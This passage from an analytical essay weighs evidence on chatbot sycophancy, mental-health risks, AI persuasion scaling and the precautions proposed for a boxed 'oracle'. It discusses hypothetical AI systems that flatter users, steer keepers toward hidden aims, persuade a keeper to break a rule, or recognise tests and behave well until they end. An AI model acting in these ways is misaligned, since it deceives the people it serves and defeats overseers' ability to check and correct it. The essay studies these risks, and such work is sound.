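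The model that sorted the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes labeled identical advice differently because of a phrase such as "you know best". Such random errors make any preference look weaker than it is, so a modest preference for or against disempowering replies could have gone unnoticed.

### OpenAI's estimates

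OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) instead estimates the share of users who show signs of a mental health emergency or unhealthy attachment, regardless of how ChatGPT replies. The last column of the table applies these rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, as the technology newsletter Platformer did.

| What users show | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
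|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI also warns that its detection methods produce false positives and that the estimates may change substantially as the methods improve.

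OpenAI's figures include people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT and people it answered well, so they are not a count of people it harmed. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. Some press coverage treated the figures as a count of harm anyway. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, called them perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that follow validation by a sycophantic chatbot. The article also puts the number of people with suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

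People in distress also seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half did. ChatGPT would therefore have many distressed users even if it never worsened anyone's mental health.

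Researchers would need to know how often ChatGPT answers distressed users badly to estimate how many of them are harmed. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but did not give the rate before or after. A reduction of 65% could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the 2025 rates still applied, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million signs of suicidal planning. MentalHealthBench cannot confirm these estimates, because it tests models' responses to 1,215 invented conversations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the mix of subjects in those conversations does not reflect how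 often they come up in ChatGPT.

Outside tests suggest that the replies have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. A typical distressed user may therefore face less risk now than in 2025, even though there are more such users.

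### From a rate to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. The assumed 100 million suits a service the size of ChatGPT, but the rate comes from Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites estimates of 18 to 30 million users for Claude. If each user had one conversation a day, the same rate would give roughly 14,000 to 23,000 such conversations a day.

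Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they cannot say how many people had severe ones. At 76,000 a day, there would be 532,000 severe conversations in a week. These could come from 532,000 people who had one each, or from only 76,000 people who had one every day. Heavy use seems likely in the worst cases, since the 19 people in Moore's study had about 250 conversations each.

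OpenAI's 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania is a weekly figure, which isn't enough to work out a yearly total. That total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people did each week.

A low failure rate per reply can also add up over a long conversation. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At the 99% rate, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. In practice, failures probably cluster, so more conversations would have none and others would have many.

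The number of people harmed is a separate figure, and estimating it requires a comparison. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 people who had severe conversations with an assistant and 1,000 similar people who did not. If 100 people in the first group and 60 in the second went through a breakup within a year, the conversations would account for about 40 of the 100 breakups in the first group, and some of those 40 might have been for the best. Neither company has published such a comparison, so their figures can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how many users were harmed.

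### Companies measuring their own products

Both companies' results depend heavily on what they chose to count. Anthropic's headline rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 counts only cases with severe potential. Adding the mild and moderate cases would raise the rate for reality distortion from 1 in 1,300 to nearly 1 in 45. Many mild cases are trivial, so leaving them out is defensible, but so is including them.

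Anthropic also used its own models to judge each other. If Opus shares a weakness with the models it rated, such as a tendency to believe one-sided accounts of quarrels, it would miss the conversations in which that weakness did harm. In the study's favour, two of the four researchers have affiliations outside Anthropic, and the team published its instructions to the models so that other companies could repeat the analysis. *Who’s in Charge?* was also presented at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, and its findings on approval and on the rise during 2025 are unfavourable to the company.

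Critics have raised similar concerns about OpenAI. Landymore notes that the company relied on its own benchmarks to show that GPT-5 had improved. Diario TI makes the same point about MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI designed, published and scored with its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mills Rodrigo blames the general lack of knowledge about AI and mental health partly on deliberate secrecy by the large technology companies.

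Without access to real conversations, outsiders have to build their own tests, and companies can dispute how realistic those are. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers, who it said spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, published a test the same day using more than a dozen test accounts. The test found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when suicide or self-harm came up on teenage accounts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before its parental controls were fully active, which Common Sense Media disputed.

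OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their assistants for mental health support, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. But its test measures how models respond to those simulated users, so Transluce cannot use it to check either company's estimate of how many real users are at risk.

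## What carries over to an oracle more capable than people

Nobody has built the oracle described in the 2012 warning, so any conclusion about it has to extrapolate from weaker systems. Several experiments have compared how well models of different sizes and ages persuade people, so there is at least a trend to extrapolate for the premise that persuasiveness grows with capability.

### Persuasion and model size

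In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models of early 2024. Each model wrote 30 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. Almost 26,000 Americans each read one message by a model or a person, or none, and then gave their opinion. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the 22 open models identical training in following instructions.

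A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the fitted line was

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(*N* / 37.9)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds 2.9 points (1.26 × ln(10)), whether the model grows from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages people wrote.

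Even this slope may overstate how much more persuasive larger models would be. The researchers scored the messages for whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Smaller models scored lower, while the two commercial models got full marks. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Much of the slope may therefore come from small models that could not write a coherent argument, and large models have no room left to improve on that. However, the experiment did not properly test this explanation, and a 200-word message gives a very capable model little chance to use any other abilities it has.

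Model size matters more in conversations. In their 2025 study of conversations with British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points of persuasion (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, but only 0.32 points among models whose developers had finished training them by their own methods, and that smaller gain could easily have been zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably much larger.

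The average chatbot in that study moved people by 9.4 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, doubling this effect would take about 800,000 times as much computing power. At the top of the confidence interval for that rate, it would still take about 26,000 times as much.

Hackenburg stressed in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive commercial ones. If persuasion depended only on size, the growth premise would look weak.

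### How much depends on the curve

Suppose a developer builds a model with 30 trillion parameters. That is a hundred times the 300 billion that Hackenburg and colleagues assumed for the two commercial models in their single-message study, because the models' real sizes are secret. They fitted several curves to their data, and the predicted gain in persuasion depends heavily on which one we extend.

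| Curve | Shape | Error when predicting a model left out of the fit | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Levels off | 1.40 | 1.25 points |
| Power law | Keeps rising | 1.51 | Perhaps 5 points |
| Log-linear | Adds the same amount with each tenfold increase | 1.47 | 5.8 points |

The last gain, 2 × 2.9 points, comes from extending the line in the previous section. It is larger than the power law's gain, probably because the researchers estimated that line by a different method. The three curves fit the existing data almost equally well, yet the largest gain is more than four times the smallest.

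Hackenburg and colleagues favour the log-logistic curve. It fits slightly better than the other two, and its advantage grows if the commercial models had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest. But the curves differ most at sizes nobody has tested.

The researchers also considered only curves with diminishing returns. If an ability useful for persuasion, such as accurately predicting how a particular reader will react, appeared only in much more capable models, no curve fitted to these 24 models would reveal it. We can use the extrapolation to estimate how persuasive larger models will be if they persuade in the same way as current ones, but an oracle might persuade differently.

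### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage were also more persuasive than an advertisement the team had tested earlier.

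An earlier study by the same group found no significant difference in persuasiveness between campaign advertisements and an older model, Claude 3.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI have made models substantially more persuasive. But neither of their new experiments included an older model, so the difference between the studies' results could also come from changes in participants or procedure. The comparison with advertising also favors the chatbots, which had a whole conversation to persuade people.

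Their data do allow a rough check. Both experiments, in August and November 2025, included Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing each developer's older and newer models. The table shows by how many percentage points each model's effect exceeded Grok 4's.

| Developer | Models (August, then November) | Lead on minimum wage | Lead on immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2, then 6.0 | 3.6, then 7.3 |
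| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0, then 3.8 | 0.2, then 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4, then 2.9 | 2.1, then 3.2 |

All six leads grew, which supports the growth premise. But several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the chatbots argued against each person's existing view only in the second experiment. A more capable model can also be less persuasive. Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive model, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult expert-level exam.

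*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives stronger support. It summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change people's minds on nine controversial topics. Generally more capable models succeeded more often, and advanced reasoning models did especially well. We can't tell from this correlation how much of the effect is due to intelligence and how much to post-training, but that may not matter much for the growth premise, since a future oracle would have both.

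None of this research measures how readers' defences change, which is the other half of the growth premise. People might get better at resisting chatbots as they gain experience with them, or they might come to trust them more.

### Possible ceilings

Persuasion might also level off because of limits in people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories that suggest hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

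Reading time limits how much an AI can say to persuade someone. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation of 14 minutes. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need eight of those minutes to read them, so the AI could not have doubled its output without making the conversation longer. Adding claims also has diminishing returns. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as their analysis assumes, doubling the claims from 37 to 74 would add only about 2.6 points.

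But a more capable system might choose better arguments instead of adding more. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, though the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive. In their conversations, persuasion was most strongly associated with suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, and had no clear association with the use of sources and numbers. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action because someone already seems convinced. Still, the findings make it doubtful that reading speed limits every kind of persuasion.

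Knowledge and firmly held beliefs offer some protection against persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The people in charge of an oracle would presumably know its subject well, but people would build an oracle largely to answer questions beyond their own knowledge, where knowledge protects them least.

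Trust might increase an oracle's influence as it becomes more capable, rather than put a ceiling on that influence. If an oracle has answered a thousand checkable questions correctly, its keepers have good reason to believe its next answer, even one they cannot check. A more capable oracle would earn more of this trust, so a rare dishonest answer could do more damage. However, a keeper who catches an oracle lying may stop believing it, which would limit its influence.

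Limited attention protects an oracle's keepers less than it protects the public, and a ceiling on the average effect may not protect them either, because the oracle needs to persuade only one of them. Suppose ten keepers each talk to the oracle once a day for 30 days, and each conversation has a 0.1% chance of persuading the keeper to break a rule. If the chances are independent, the oracle has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, or 95% if the chance per conversation is 1%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since someone who has refused 20 times may be someone who always refuses. But we can learn little from measured averages about how the most persuadable keeper would respond on their worst day.

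### Whether present findings are a lower bound

A common argument for the steering premise is that present assistants influence people with no known plan to do so. They change opinions, make people more confident that they are in the right and, in rare cases, reinforce delusions. A system with a plan could use all of these effects deliberately. On this argument, the influence we see today is the least we should expect from an oracle with aims of its own.

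Some of the measurements are lower bounds in a narrower sense, on what a system could do if someone wanted it to persuade. Nobody had trained the models in the single-message study to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that models with such training could have larger effects. In the conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model chose only among drafts that followed the same strategy. It could probably have done better by choosing among strategies as well.

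Accidental influence can fall as AI systems become more capable, because developers can remove some of the faults that cause it. GPT-5.4 is more capable than GPT-4o but produced far fewer delusional replies on the same conversations. The broader argument assumes that a more capable system would keep the faults of today's assistants and also influence people deliberately, and the first part of that assumption may not hold. The argument is sounder as a claim about ability, because it is hard to see why a system that predicted people better would be worse at persuading them if it tried.

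Greater ability does not give an oracle an aim of its own, however. If two sisters disagree about selling a house they have inherited, a flattering assistant will side with each of them in private, while an assistant with a hidden reason to want the house sold would have to argue against the sister who wants to keep it.

Training on approval discourages that kind of disappointment. Users tend to give worse ratings to an assistant that opposes them, so the training that produces sycophancy also penalizes steering them where they don't want to go. To this extent, more sycophancy could mean less steering, and vice versa.

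The rivalry disappears where several answers would please the user equally. A sister who has decided to sell might be just as happy with any of three estate agents. An assistant could flatter her about the decision and still send every seller to the same agent without losing approval. Neither measures of sycophancy nor users' ratings would detect this.

### What flattery can tell us about aims

An assistant trained on approval would probably flatter its users whether or not it had a hidden aim, so even frequent flattery gives almost no direct evidence of one.

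Sycophancy in current assistants provides some indirect evidence about a more capable oracle, mainly about the safeguards. If OpenAI's release tests could miss the flattery in its April 2025 update, a developer's tests could also miss a subtler trait. A system with an aim of its own could exploit the trust that flattery earns by agreeing with users at first and influencing them only on a question that mattered to its aim.

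A reward that depends on what people do later could give an oracle an aim that nobody intended, as in the simulated smoking experiment. Suppose an oracle answers 70% of hard questions correctly and 99% of easy ones, and its developers reward its accuracy over a whole year. An answer that leads the keepers to ask easier questions would raise the oracle's reward, even if it were slightly misleading. If the developers instead reward each answer separately, the oracle gains nothing from changing the next question.

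This incentive is very different from a plan to take power. A corporation also has aims that differ from its customers', and most customers still benefit from dealing with it. But laws and competition protect those customers, and they may protect people less well against a system that understands people better than people understand it.

Reports in 2026 also described tool-using AI agents putting pressure on real people. These agents are a different case because they have a task to complete, can take actions and can see whether the pressure worked, whereas an oracle can only answer what people ask.

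### The classical precautions

The precautions proposed in 2012 would make an oracle somewhat less useful. Evidence suggests that most of them would reduce an assistant's influence on its users but not eliminate it.

Limiting the oracle to short answers has the best evidence. In the test at human speed, making the AI's messages shorter and slower reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%. But Chen and colleagues found large effects with fairly brief chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment, about a third of what the AI in the 2026 comparison with experts typically wrote. Allowing only "yes" or "no" is much stricter, though twenty such replies are still enough to pick out one option from more than a million. The keepers choose the questions, however, so the oracle could exploit this only if it also influenced what they asked.

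Banning conversation has a similar effect to shortening messages. Based on Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of conversations with single messages, limiting GPT-4o to one message would remove about 29% of its persuasive effect, and limiting GPT-4.5 would remove about 34%. If interaction adds little, as *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* suggests, the ban would achieve even less. These figures come from conversations of a few minutes and may understate the danger of very long ones. In *DelusionEval*, models responded worse to suicidal users when 350 messages preceded the excerpt. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to conversations of one hour or twenty hours, which would be the most direct test of the old advice.

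Resets could plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Chatbots in the logs of people with delusions tended to repeat their own earlier delusional messages, so clearing those messages might break the pattern. But the sycophantic chatbots in the three-week study affected their users' social satisfaction without remembering anything between conversations. Comparing the same assistant with and without memory over the same period would show how much resets help.

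Resetting an oracle clears its memory, but its keeper still remembers their earlier conversations. Suppose each conversation moves a keeper 10 points towards some conclusion, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. If they talked once a month, the shift measured right after each conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If they talked every week and 80% of the shift remained each time, it would level off at 50 points. These figures assume that every conversation shifts the keeper as much as the first, which is unlikely, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Resets would work better if keepers also took turns, because each keeper's shift would have more time to fade between conversations.

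A warning's effect depends on its content. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, however, reduced its effect by 28%. Unlike the label, this warning gave people a reason to distrust the message. In the mathematical model of delusional spirals, a warning about sycophancy also reduced the danger but did not remove it.

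If keepers combined short answers with a specific warning, and the two reductions of about 30% compounded, roughly half the persuasive effect would remain. No experiment has tested the combination. A strong warning would also lead keepers to reject some correct answers, which is another reason to prefer answers they can check.

### Who expects superhuman persuasion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Hackenburg and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion one of the most plausible and concerning dangers of future AI.

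Whether Altman's prediction has come true depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means persuading better than the best available people, AI has arguably achieved it in typed conversation with strangers. Hackenburg (2026), in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, used the phrase "superhuman persuasion" to introduce a talk on his contests between AI and expert persuaders. But the word can also mean finding arguments that people could not resist or would never have thought of, and the human-speed test gave no sign that AI can do this.

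Hackenburg and colleagues think conversational AI will probably keep getting more persuasive, mostly through better post-training and instructions rather than greater size. They add that developers may run short of computing power for ever larger models.

Doubters draw on much of the same research. Paul Röttger, one of the researchers on the single-message study, stressed that leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. His university, Bocconi, summarised the study's result as a sign that an "AI persuasion apocalypse" may not be imminent, at least not from larger models alone. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2026), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, doubt that AI removes the old obstacles to changing public opinion, such as limited attention and existing attitudes.

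Much of this disagreement is about mass persuasion, where reach matters as much as skill. Even if AI will not transform elections, the 2012 warning could still be right, because it is about a few people who read every word. For those readers, the main disagreement is whether persuasion has a limit that greater intelligence cannot raise. The experiments cannot settle this, because every model tested was weaker than people at some of the relevant skills, and none was released after May 2026.

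### Observations that would change the assessment

Each premise would gain or lose support from results that researchers could realistically obtain.

| Premise | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | In a long field trial, people with access to an assistant make different important decisions from people without one. | The same trial finds no difference, even on subjects the users knew little about. |
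| Selection | A developer removes human approval from the reward but changes nothing else, and misleading or flattering answers become much rarer. | Models trained only on verified answers flatter and mislead people just as much. |
| Steering | Without instructions, a system moves users with opposite wishes towards one outcome, and continues when the facts favour another. | Its answers follow the facts in such tests, and the same tests reliably expose aims that researchers have planted in other models. |
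| Growth | With the same warnings and time to check, comparable readers resist each new generation of models less than the last. | Readers' resistance keeps pace over several generations of increasingly capable models. |

The planted aims matter for the steering premise because a test that finds nothing may be a poor test. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and our tests detect 80% of planted aims and wrongly flag 5% of systems that have none. If the system passes, the chance that it has a hidden aim falls to about 2%.

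This reassurance holds only if hidden aims that arise on their own are as easy to find as planted ones. A system more capable than its testers might recognise a test and answer carefully until it was over. If the tests caught only 10% of such systems, a pass would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to 9.5%.
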